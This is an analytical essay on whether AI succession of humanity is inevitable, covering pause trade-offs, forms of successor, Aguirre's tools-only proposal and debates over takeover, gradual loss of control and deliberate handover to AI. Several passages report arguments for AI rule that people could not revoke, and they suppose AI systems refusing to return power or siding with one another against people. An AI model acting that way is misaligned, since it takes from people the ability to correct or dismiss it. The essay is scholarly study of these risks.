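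If the aim is humanity's survival, the danger of waiting is that something else destroys everyone first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting helps until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes 22 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes the same kind of comparison. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk than that.

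People now alive also have different interests. Bostrom notes that someone old or very ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy teenager. The conflict would be smaller if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would add less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Alexander hopes that expert-level AI could cure cancer by 2035, well before superintelligence arrives in Plan A. Bostrom expects slower gains because new treatments need clinical trials, but even those gains would make delaying superintelligence less harmful than delaying all AI.

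Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse another when they needed it. Work might move to secret military projects, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. Governments might build oppressive surveillance systems to enforce the pause. These dangers count most against a hasty or badly enforced pause, and some, such as the growth of surveillance, also apply to Plan A.

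### Whether delay only postpones the same end

Even if AI will eventually take over government, delaying that from 2030 to 2040 would give eight billion people ten more years of self-government, which is valuable in itself. Similarly, most people think doctors' work is worthwhile even though it can only postpone death.

Delaying superintelligence can also change its outcome, even if it doesn't prevent its arrival. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. If he is even roughly right, people could fare very differently if superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

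The sceptic is right that a delay makes little difference in the long run if people waste it. With a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, a complete halt for the first ten years would raise the chance that people still govern after a thousand years only from 0.0045 to 0.0050 per cent. Borretti, who doubts that any preparation could make superintelligence safe for people, would also see little lasting benefit in a ten-year delay.

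Preparation helps much more if the hazard can fall over time. Suppose people used the ten years to halve the starting rate of the fast-falling hazard, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The total hazard would drop from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of never losing government to AI would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. Halving a constant hazard of 1 per cent would only double the average wait before that loss, from 100 years to 200.

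## Form: what would come after present-day humans

Two people could agree that succession will happen in 2040 and still expect very different lives for their grandchildren. One might imagine them running the world with improved brains, and the other might imagine them dead. Succession requires only that present-day humans no longer hold most of the power, so it could take at least five forms:

- Augmented humans: people whose drugs, implants or altered genes give them abilities far beyond anyone's today.
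- Uploaded minds: computer emulations of particular people's brains.
- AI shaped by human culture and values: systems that were never people, but learned from them and care about much of what they care about.
- Indifferent AI: systems that care about neither people nor anything people value.
- Lasting coexistence: present-day humans live on indefinitely beside something more capable.

Coexistence can accompany any of the other four forms, because it describes what happens to everyone who is not a successor. It counts as succession only if the more capable party holds most of the power. If people kept control of machines far cleverer than themselves, the machines would not have succeeded them, even though people would no longer be the most capable beings on Earth.

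### Replaced, continued or joined

In all five cases present-day humans lose most of their influence, by definition. Whether humanity still exists depends partly on what "humanity" means. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes two definitions in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. The narrow definition covers only the species *Homo sapiens*, while the broad one also includes any successors, even entirely non-biological ones, though some writers add that these must have a moral status comparable to ours.

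| Outcome | Humanity as our species | Humanity in the broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented humans | Continued, unless the changes produce a new species and nobody stays as they were | Continued |
| Uploaded minds | Replaced if no biological people remain, otherwise joined | Continued |
| AI shaped by human culture and values | Replaced if no biological people remain, otherwise joined | Continued, or joined if people remain |
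| Indifferent AI | Replaced if no biological people remain, otherwise joined | Replaced if no people remain, on most versions |
| Lasting coexistence | Joined | Joined |

Augmentation is hard to classify because it could happen gradually. Each generation might be able to have children with the next, even if the first and the last could not. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not mind if our species slowly evolved into a more able one, which suggests that they want to preserve something other than the species itself.

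People disagree about uploads because they disagree about what makes someone the same person. Bostrom defines a successful upload as one that preserves the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, but sceptics doubt that any upload could do this. If the scan used to make an upload left the brain unharmed, the patient could meet the upload and would still expect to die one day, which suggests that the upload is a new person. A believer might answer that a person is a pattern, which can continue in two places. Asking the upload wouldn't settle this, since anything with all the patient's memories would sincerely claim to be the patient.

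Toby Ord would count new kinds of moral agent as part of humanity, which could include AI with humanlike values. Bostrom defines humanity even more broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life. Taken literally, this includes an AI that killed everyone and covered the planet with solar panels. Bostrom would hardly call that survival, so his definition needs a further condition about values or consciousness, which people would have to agree on.

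Finneron-Burns thinks neither definition is right. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, replacement by uploads or AI would end humanity even if they could do everything people do. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that it may matter to us that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference to the universe. This explains why many people would feel a loss, but it doesn't settle what counts as humanity for everyone. Someone who talked every evening to an upload of their mother might feel kinship with it too.

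### Sutton's either-or conclusion

Sutton's conclusion covers several of these outcomes. He told Patel that there will be succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". Even if one of the two is certain to succeed present-day humans, his four steps don't favour either, since "the most intelligent things" could be machines or people with better brains. His argument therefore doesn't show that AI will replace our species.

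There are other reasons to expect AI to surpass present-day humans before augmented humans do. Developers can train a new model in months, whereas a child with edited genes takes about twenty years to grow up, and brain implants need surgery and long trials. But this depends on what governments allow. A long halt to AI research would improve the chances of augmented humans coming first if medical research continued.

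Sutton's phrase "AI-enabled" also suggests that very advanced AI will exist before augmented people do, if people need it to augment themselves. Augmented people could then become the successors only if the AI helped them or if people still controlled it. So the augmented future that Sutton offers as an alternative to AI may depend on people first controlling AI.

His conclusion could also come true in a way that few people would call replacement. Suppose every adult took a treatment in 2040 that vastly improved memory and reasoning, and these same adults were running the world in 2050. Heavily augmented humans would hold power, so succession would have happened, but nobody would have died or lost the right to vote. Human extinction would satisfy his conclusion equally well, so his argument gives little guidance about which outcome to expect.

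### What people can choose

Sutton also told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to count AI systems as part of humanity. People could call them offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say "they're not us" and be horrified. He found this puzzling because people hold such views so strongly that they don't feel like choices.

People can choose how to describe whatever comes after present-day humans, but the description doesn't change what it is. When astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006, its orbit did not change. If AI systems killed everyone, calling those systems human would not bring anyone back. People also can't decide by agreement whether an upload is conscious or whether an AI cares about them.

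A description can still have consequences if people act on it. A country that classified AI systems as members of humanity might let them own property and vote, which would move power to them faster. People should therefore argue about such rights directly rather than settle them by deciding what to call the machines.

Sutton recommends pride, and defends it by taking "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects designers to understand the minds they build and so be able to change them. His expectation doesn't fit today's AI very well, because developers train their systems and cannot be sure which values result. Sutton, who considers large language models a dead end, may have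 later systems in mind. Patel worried about power passing so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand", and that worry would apply to any successor built before people understood it.

Patel would rather choose the successor's character. He compared AI to children. He said parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but can teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

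### Separate machines and transformed people

Torres spent ten years in the movement that hopes for a posthuman future and now campaigns against it. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that journalists notice only one kind of replacement, in which people build separate AI systems that displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". In the other kind, people become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Supporters of the second kind often object strongly to the first.

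Altman has said that OpenAI does not want to build entities to replace people, but according to Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), he has also argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Both statements can be sincere if he thinks a merged being would still be human. Torres also recounts a 2025 interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres therefore considers "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains what "human" means.

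Torres argues that transformation would probably end the species too. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would serve no purpose but still use up resources, so the posthumans would have no reason to keep them. Some people hope to create posthumans without losing *Homo sapiens*. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and considers it totally implausible. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) concludes that even if companies aligned superintelligence with their own vision, our species would "almost certainly die out".

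Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, have a good reply about the value of the species. Bostrom sees no reason to think that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value", and says that a transformation could be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. Torres's own distinction between going extinct and being extinct supports this reply. A pandemic that wiped out humanity would kill billions, but if everyone alive chose to be transformed, the species could disappear without any early deaths. Only its absence afterwards could then be bad, and transhumanists think that what was valuable about it would remain.

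That reply assumes everyone agrees to change. Torres says practically nobody on Earth wants posthumans to take over, and the vast majority don't want to become uploaded minds. Torres cites no survey, but even if only a tenth of humanity refused, hundreds of millions of ordinary people would remain, and their fate would depend on how posthumans treated them.

Torres's argument is weaker here, because people don't get rid of others just for being useless. The first posthumans would have parents and friends who had stayed as they were, and feeding them would take few of a very advanced civilisation's resources. These ties might fade over many generations, and competition for land could make supporting such people feel like a greater burden. Some influential thinkers also welcome the end of the species. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, reasons that AI would live much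 better lives than people, and so "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for it. Torres has identified a real danger in both kinds of succession, but "almost certainly" is too strong for a prediction about the motives of beings that don't exist yet.

Coexistence may also be less comfortable than it sounds, because humans could survive alongside AI without deciding anything important. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect that if the coming growth in intelligence follows the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions, it will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears". One such transition produced the mitochondria that power our cells. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Mitochondria have flourished there for well over a billion years but can no longer survive on their own. Humans could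 become just as entangled with AI, and last just as long.

### Kelly's telephones and iPhones

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks broad kinds of technology are inevitable but particular versions are not. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not," he says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*. Like Mechanize's founders, he compares technology to water running down a valley, but he adds that nobody can predict each raindrop's path and that people have a great deal of choice about the details.

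*Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay Kevin Kelly wrote for The Technium in about 2009, separates two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, almost any possible invention is inevitable because some tinkerer will eventually build one. In the strong sense, a technology must also spread so widely that changing tastes can't stop it. His example is the picture phone. An artist drew one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938, and AT&T offered a commercial service after the 1964 World's Fair. AT&T's service never had more than about 500 subscribers, and the company cancelled it. When Kelly wrote, he could make free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, but few people bothered. Video calling has since become ordinary, more than a century after the drawing, but as software on devices that people had bought for other reasons.

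If AI follows this pattern, machines that outthink people may be inevitable, but who owns them, what they are for and how independent they are would remain open. Kelly takes roughly this view. In Freethink's *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, he treats as uncertain whether a few companies or many people will control AI, and whether it will mostly assist workers or replace them. He also expects many different AIs, not one. That counts against a single ruling machine, but many AIs could still hold most of the power between them.

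It is hard to decide what counts as a broad kind. AI government might be like the telephone, which was bound to arrive in some form, or like the iPhone, which one company happened to design. Kelly suggests that a technology is more inevitable the more it advances certain long-term trends, including complexity, sentience and opportunity, and he also asks whether it increases free will. AI government would do well on complexity but badly on human free will, so his test is inconclusive.

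His treatment of human cloning is more helpful. He thinks the power to clone people will inevitably grow, but that people may choose not to use it. The power to build a successor could likewise be inevitable even if nobody has to build one. But a single cloned baby would change very little, whereas a single superintelligence might be enough to take control, so it could matter far more whether anyone ever builds one.

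Choosing between versions of a technology may seem "a degraded arena for exercising free will", according to a Bookforum review of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*. That description fits a choice between two phones better than a choice between an AI that obeys people and one that doesn't, because the latter determines who governs.

Kelly's evidence is also limited. Like Mechanize's founders, Kelly (2010) relies in *What Technology Wants* on simultaneous discoveries, such as Darwin's and Wallace's discovery of natural selection. Such cases don't show that societies must put an idea to use. Kelly admits that inevitability can't be proved with only one history to study. He also says that prohibiting technologies doesn't work and that people can steer them only by using them, but people have so far steered human cloning mainly by banning it.

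### Aguirre's plan to build only tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes developing AI without creating a successor to humans. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else. Aguirre would allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks or is weak in at least one of the three properties. Systems strong in all three would need approval before training and guarantees of safety before use, and superintelligence would be prohibited.

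Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people would lose surprisingly little by not building AGI. It says that AlphaFold needed only a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, and that doctors and scientists with good tools could do much of what people hope to get from AGI. It accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, and calls this a real loss. Under its proposal, people would make the important decisions, and any part of a system that acted alone would need a guarantee that gives the chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. Mathematicians can already prove such guarantees for simple properties of short programs, such as whether a person can switch the program off, but doing so for large AI systems is still a goal.

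Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets out the law that would enforce this. Governments would limit the computing used for any AI system to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. Developers of systems that combined all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. The United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence and then agree on ways to verify each other's compliance.

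Chips could do much of the checking. A chip can contain a secret key for signing messages, and the time it takes to return a signed reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply comes back within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since light travels about 1,200 kilometres in that time. As in Plan A, chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive permission. Aguirre thinks governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, because so few make the chips.

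Kelly acknowledges that the limits on computing would weaken with time. In *Slop Style*, a page of posts published on Making the Inevitable Obvious in autumn 2026, he says that the computing needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, just holding AI's abilities steady would mean lowering the limit a hundredfold in about four and a half years, from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁵. A cluster costing about $5 million in 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in several months, so governments would be policing far more than a few giant data centres. Kelly expects that within about a decade an individual will be able to afford to train a model like today's best.

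The limit of 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre proposed in March 2025 may already be out of date. No AI system had used that many operations at the time, but the time horizons that METR measures have since become much longer. If developers achieved these gains within the limit, it would not have prevented highly capable agents. If they exceeded the limit, enforcing it now would mean withdrawing models that people already use, which is much harder than forbidding models that don't exist.

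### Whether tools would stay tools

Critics of such plans object that tools tend to turn into agents, and Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote. He says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a short program could ask a question-answering AI for the next step towards some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The program and the AI would together be an agent, even though the AI would still only be answering questions.

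Aguirre suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tool less useful to honest customers, such as a hospital manager who wants a plan for a staffing crisis. Employers also have the motive that Mechanize describes for preferring agents to tools, since an agent doesn't need a person beside it. Developers have already been moving toward agents. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but its successors can work through long tasks on their own.

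The legal definition in the appendixes is meant to close this gap by requiring that a passive system have very little ability to act without direct human control, "even under modest modification". But if a short program counts as a modest modification, hardly any highly capable general model would qualify as passive, and the law would have to treat most of them as full AGI. That would make it much stricter than Aguirre's promise of plentiful tools suggests. If a short program doesn't count, the definition allows the systems he fears.

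A law against converting AI tools into agents would probably work in the clear cases and lead to long disputes about the others, as American federal law on machine guns has. That law treats a part designed solely to turn a rifle into a machine gun as a machine gun itself, which covers many conversions. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast. A law on AI conversions would be hardest to enforce against people who had downloaded a model's weights, so Aguirre would also restrict which models developers could release.

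Aguirre does not claim that the law, even if it held, would keep people in charge for ever. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, he rejects the inevitability of superintelligence as "a choice masquerading as fate", but he would let people build controllable AGI later, or even decide that machines should run the world, after careful research and a global discussion. Scott Alexander wants to keep that option because, in words Torres quotes, a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". If enough people agreed with him, they might abandon the tools-only world even if no tool had escaped control.

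## Control: takeover, gradual loss and deliberate handover

People might choose to give up a tools-only world because they want smarter machines, but they could also lose authority over their societies without choosing to. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes. In a gradual loss, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, people delegate one task after another until AI makes most of the important decisions, though nobody decided that it should. In a handover, people deliberately give AI lasting authority over society's direction. People might also keep their authority while AI does most of the work of government, much as ministers now leave officials to draft laws.

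Calling one of these outcomes inevitable is a different claim in each case:

| Outcome | What "inevitable" would mean | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI will try to seize power, and people will be too weak to stop it | AI that never tries, or people who can stop it |
| Gradual loss | People will keep delegating, because anyone who refuses falls behind | An agreement that binds the main competitors |
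| Handover | People will choose to give AI lasting authority | People refusing |
| People keep authority | AI will never manage to seize power, and people will never give it away | One lasting takeover, gradual loss or handover |

A handover of control to AI is by definition a decision, so people must be able to refuse it. If they could not refuse AI government, they would not have handed over control, even if they had signed an agreement to do so. A handover can therefore be inevitable only if people are certain to choose it. Some choices are that predictable, but a forecast that people will choose AI government depends on their reasons for wanting it, and they may change their minds if they learn something that undermines those reasons.

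Real events can mix these categories. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. This was formally a handover, but it was also a takeover, because the police had already arrested many Communist members and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. An AI that won a referendum by deceiving voters would be a similar case.

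It also matters who decides. If the heads of one company or government chose to give AI lasting authority over everyone, the rest of humanity would not have chosen it. For most people, that would differ little from a takeover.

### The lab employee's remark

When *Handing over humanity* appeared on 11 November 2026, Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and had already found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The AI lab employee who could see no other option mentioned it "the way one states a banal fact about tides". He added that it was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

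His remark makes two claims. The first is that once superintelligence exists, AI is certain to rule permanently. The second, made in passing, is that superintelligence is something "which we cannot stop at this point". His conclusion depends on the second claim, but he gives no reason for it.

*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Teslo, who says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. They presumably think an outside force could stop them, so they may not believe that what they are doing is inevitable.

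Scott Alexander, who helped to write Plan A, thinks that a global pause offers the best chance of survival and is worth working for. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety gave such a pause a slim chance. They became more hopeful when ChatGPT alerted the public to what AI could do and public opinion changed. This suggests that whether a pause is possible depends partly on what voters and governments want. The obstacles are also fairly specific. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for checking data centres under an agreement between the United States and China would take one or two years to get ready. Governments may still not act, but the employee's "cannot" may mean "probably will not".

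Alexander also has a backup plan in case the race continues. The leading companies that take safety seriously would pause together for as long as their lead allowed, spend that time on alignment research, and release superintelligence just before a less careful rival could. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to a much cruder plan, in which the good guys build powerful AI first because they are the good guys. The two plans differ in how the leaders would use their lead, but in both, a few companies would decide for everyone else when superintelligence arrived, so neither is a good route to a handover with humanity's consent.

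The employee also said he could see no option other than AI rule, but he himself mentioned that everyone might die. Taken literally, he was predicting that either AI would rule or humans would go extinct. It could be inevitable that one of the two will happen without either one being inevitable. He probably meant that AI rule was the only option worth choosing. That is a recommendation, which people can compare with others.

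The best argument for his recommendation starts from competition. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that refusing to defer to AI will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as it improves, and that people will be unable to control it at all once it is capable enough. If people are going to lose authority anyway, they would do better to hand it deliberately to AI systems they have good reason to trust. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a similar point in a message that Mowshowitz quotes. Roon thinks that organisations which invested in the future of machines have done best for decades, and that organisations give more of themselves to that future whatever their original goals were.

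This argument for a deliberate handover depends on the claim that people cannot prevent gradual loss of control. If the law required every company to have a person approve its purchases, none would lose business to rivals by doing so. Competition between countries is harder to limit because no government has authority over them, and a country that handed its military planning to AI might frighten its rivals into doing the same.

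### Alexander's five arrangements

Supporters of handover disagree about how much authority to give AI. Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* describes five arrangements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh shows them as stops on a slider that starts with today's human control. The first four names come from human politics, and their human versions suggest how easily people could take power back from each, although designers could build the AI versions differently.

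**Kemalist AI.** Kemal Atatürk modernised Turkey from above through a single ruling party. After his death the party allowed competitive elections, and it gave up power after losing the 1950 election. But the army saw itself as the guardian of his principles and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI guardian of this kind might return power to people, but only when it thought they were ready, and it could take that power back.

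**President Claude.** If an AI president served a fixed term, voters could replace it when the term ended, which would make this the most revocable of the five. A human president who refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to keep obeying. An AI president might not face that obstacle if its soldiers and officials were also AI systems.

In a **Parliament of Angels**, several AI systems could restrain one another. People could vote out systems they had elected, but if the systems chose their own successors, people would have to hope that enough of them sided with humans.

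Nineteenth-century critics used the name **"night watchman"** for a state that only protected people from violence, theft and fraud. People would still decide almost everything else. But the watchman would have to be stronger than anyone who might break the peace, and that could include people trying to dismiss it.

**God.** In this arrangement, people who had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned would let it choose humanity's direction as well as its own, with an instruction such as "please arrange the world as you see fit". They could not revoke this unless the AI chose to give them a way to. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring this arrangement.

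So how much an AI decides and how easily people can dismiss it are different matters. A president might decide far more than a night watchman and still be easier to remove. The logic of Alur and colleagues can express the difference. Let g stand for "people govern", and let F mean "sooner or later". People can take power back if

⟨⟨people⟩⟩F g

is true, which means that they have a strategy that restores human government whatever the AI does. With a kindly God only the weaker formula

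⟨⟨people, AI⟩⟩F g

might be true. People could govern again if the AI agreed to it. That may be good enough for someone who trusts the AI completely, but it gives people a request they can make, not a power they hold.

Alexander's supporters could answer that the power to revoke is dangerous too. A dictator might seize it and switch off the AI that was protecting everybody else. For a similar reason, many constitutions prevent a majority from removing some rights. Germany's, for example, forbids amendments that would abandon its basic commitment to human dignity.

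This is a good reason to make the AI hard to dismiss, but a poor reason to make dismissal impossible. An irrevocable grant of power matters only if people later want the power back. It would then stop them from mistakenly dismissing an AI that still governs well, but also from removing one that governs badly. People who are sure of the AI will worry more about dismissing it by mistake. But Alexander's proposal assumes they have already established that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts they ever could. Requiring two large majorities ten years apart to dismiss the AI would guard against a sudden panic or a coup while still allowing people to remove it.

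### What the company leaders said

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the mood that Teslo describes. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were his own.

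Ball's evidence against the consensus is that it predicted faster change than has occurred. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to supporters of the consensus five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more unemployment and disempowerment by now than there has been. That is a fair criticism of their timing, but weaker evidence about where things will end up. Jones and Tonetti's simulation suggests that decades of slow change can still end in full automation. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He thinks people might have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human-run ones.

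In November, the argument reached the heads of the AI companies. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic held that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were pushing back. Mowshowitz calls this framing uncharitable at best, because people have obviously given AI some decision-making power already, as he does in his own programming sessions. The phrase "decision-making power" invites equivocation because it covers both letting an AI decide how to arrange a program, which few people object to, and letting it decide who pays tax.

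EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) sets out what three of the leaders said:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 18 November that people should not willingly give AI the decisions about humanity's direction, however capable it becomes. He was talking about a handover, and treated it as something people can refuse.
- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that AI systems which build their own successors without human help could outpace people's ability to steer them. People might then lose authority that they had never agreed to give up.
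- Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied on 25 November that he did not favour giving AI political authority. He would let AI drive cars, design cancer drugs and write whole programs on its own, but said that being safer or more efficient would not make its decisions about how to govern society legitimate.

Altman and Wang could both be right. People might refuse to hand over power and still lose it because they let AI develop faster than they could follow. Elon Musk endorsed Wang's warning. According to Axios, he has also said for more than a decade that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", which is close to what Butler predicted in 1863. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is much further off because AI still fails at many routine tasks children can manage.

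Amodei distinguishes between kinds of decision, and legitimacy is a better test than ability for drawing that distinction. If ability decided who should govern, people would have to give up a power whenever AI became better at using it. Voters can change the government without showing that they are better economists than the central bank. But his argument doesn't rule out a handover that people vote for. If a majority chose AI government in a fair referendum, its authority would arguably be as legitimate as any government's, at least until there was a generation that had never been asked.

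Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, that it expects to let AI do more on its own as trust grows. It considers giving AI irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a much larger step that needs extreme caution. It wants to avoid taking that step now wherever possible, but this position rules out very little about what could happen in 2040.

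Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders reasonably suggest support for a handover. Mowshowitz checked Amodei's public statements and found them consistent, apart perhaps from one slide in a 2023 presentation. They disagree about what Amodei believes, but even a company that sincerely opposes a handover can contribute to a gradual loss of control. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it accepted, and in its stock-market filing it described each generation of models as speeding up the next in a "closed loop".

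Williams cites Teslo's estimate, based on personal impression and not a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the AI companies. Williams also describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. If both claims are roughly right, a handover in the next few years would almost certainly be the decision of a small minority. The AI researcher Gary Marcus raised the same problem about today's products, pointing out that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous systems companies release.

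### Mowshowitz's challenge

Mowshowitz dislikes a handover as much as Ball does, but he thinks its opponents have nothing to put in its place. Every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He accuses company leaders of talking vaguely about democracy while hoping that somebody, perhaps the AI itself, will work out the details later.

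Mowshowitz and the lab employee both think that superintelligence leads to AI government or something worse. The employee assumes that superintelligence is coming and concludes that AI will govern, while Mowshowitz concludes that people should not build superintelligence because he finds AI government unacceptable. Agreeing that superintelligence would lead to these outcomes is therefore no reason to accept the employee's conclusion.

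The most serious reply that Mowshowitz discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge permanently. Barak proposes that people keep control of trustworthy AI systems and use them to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones, keeping those too weak to endanger the world. He says this will fail on the current path. It would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post and takes it as further evidence that nobody has a plan.

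But a ban on superintelligence would also need enforcement, and would depend on much the same inspections. A government that could enforce Mowshowitz's ban could probably enforce Barak's speed limit too. The ban is simpler to check, since inspectors don't have to judge how fast is too fast, but it is not obviously more stable.

Other proposals accept that AI will have some authority and try to keep it within bounds. One way is to limit the areas in which it has authority, as Amodei proposes. Governments already do this with human experts. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates, but the government sets the inflation target and Parliament can change the law. The arrangement is stable because the Bank neither has nor wants an army, and because setting interest rates doesn't help it acquire other powers. Some delegations to AI would be like this, but others would spread. If an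 AI assessed everyone's taxes, decided their benefit claims and scheduled the courts, each task would be bounded, but together they would make up a good part of the government.

Another way is to divide authority among several AI systems. Suppose that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to give power back when people ask for it. With a single AI in charge, that is the risk people run. If five AI systems share power and three of them must refuse before people lose it, and if their failures are independent, the risk is

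10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. But if all five are copies of one model, they will tend to refuse together, and the risk goes back up to 10 per cent. Systems from different companies might also find that they had more in common with one another than with people. Parekh would go much further and have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people. That would make a single ruler less likely, though Kulveit's example of individuals losing ground to corporations and states shows that loyal assistants for everyone might not be enough.

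The third way is a time limit, after which authority returns to people unless they renew it. This works only if somebody other than the ruler can enforce it. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but parliament renewed it in 1937 and 1939, after Hitler had banned every other party. Time limits worked better in Rome. For about three centuries it appointed dictators in emergencies, and they normally gave up their powers within six months. The custom broke down in the first century BC, after commanders such as Sulla and Caesar had acquired armies loyal to them personally.

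If an AI is far more capable than everyone who might restrain it, it would be observing the limits in any of these proposals voluntarily. Mowshowitz's challenge is hard to answer for superintelligence of that kind, and anyone who trusts such limits is trusting the AI's character, as Alexander openly does. The challenge is easier to answer for systems that are only somewhat better than people, or better at only some things, because people could still overrule them. People could also learn which of these systems deserve more power by first granting it in limited, divided and temporary forms.

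### When people can no longer take power back

A delegation that people can withdraw whenever they like is not yet a handover, because the authority is not lasting. It can become lasting without anyone changing the terms. Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 officials who know how to run its services, and needs at least 400 of them to do so without AI. It brings in an AI system and stops hiring. If 5 per cent of the remaining officials leave each year, the number after t years is

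1000 × 0.95^t

This falls below 400 in the eighteenth year. The minister still has the legal right to dismiss the AI, but using it would now stop the services. No one makes a decision that year, and no one notices the change unless somebody is counting.

The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, on the forum LessWrong, shows how this might happen to a whole society. After AI had taken charge, people would advise it on subjects it had not mastered, perhaps philosophy or forecasting, and tell it about their values so that it could respect them. A commenter replies that advising and reviewing are not the same as doing the work from beginning to end, and that institutions can "remain intact on paper" while their members lose the competence they would need to take control back. The commenter seems right about work that takes years to learn. People could go much longer without practice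 before losing a skill that is simple or widely shared, such as voting.

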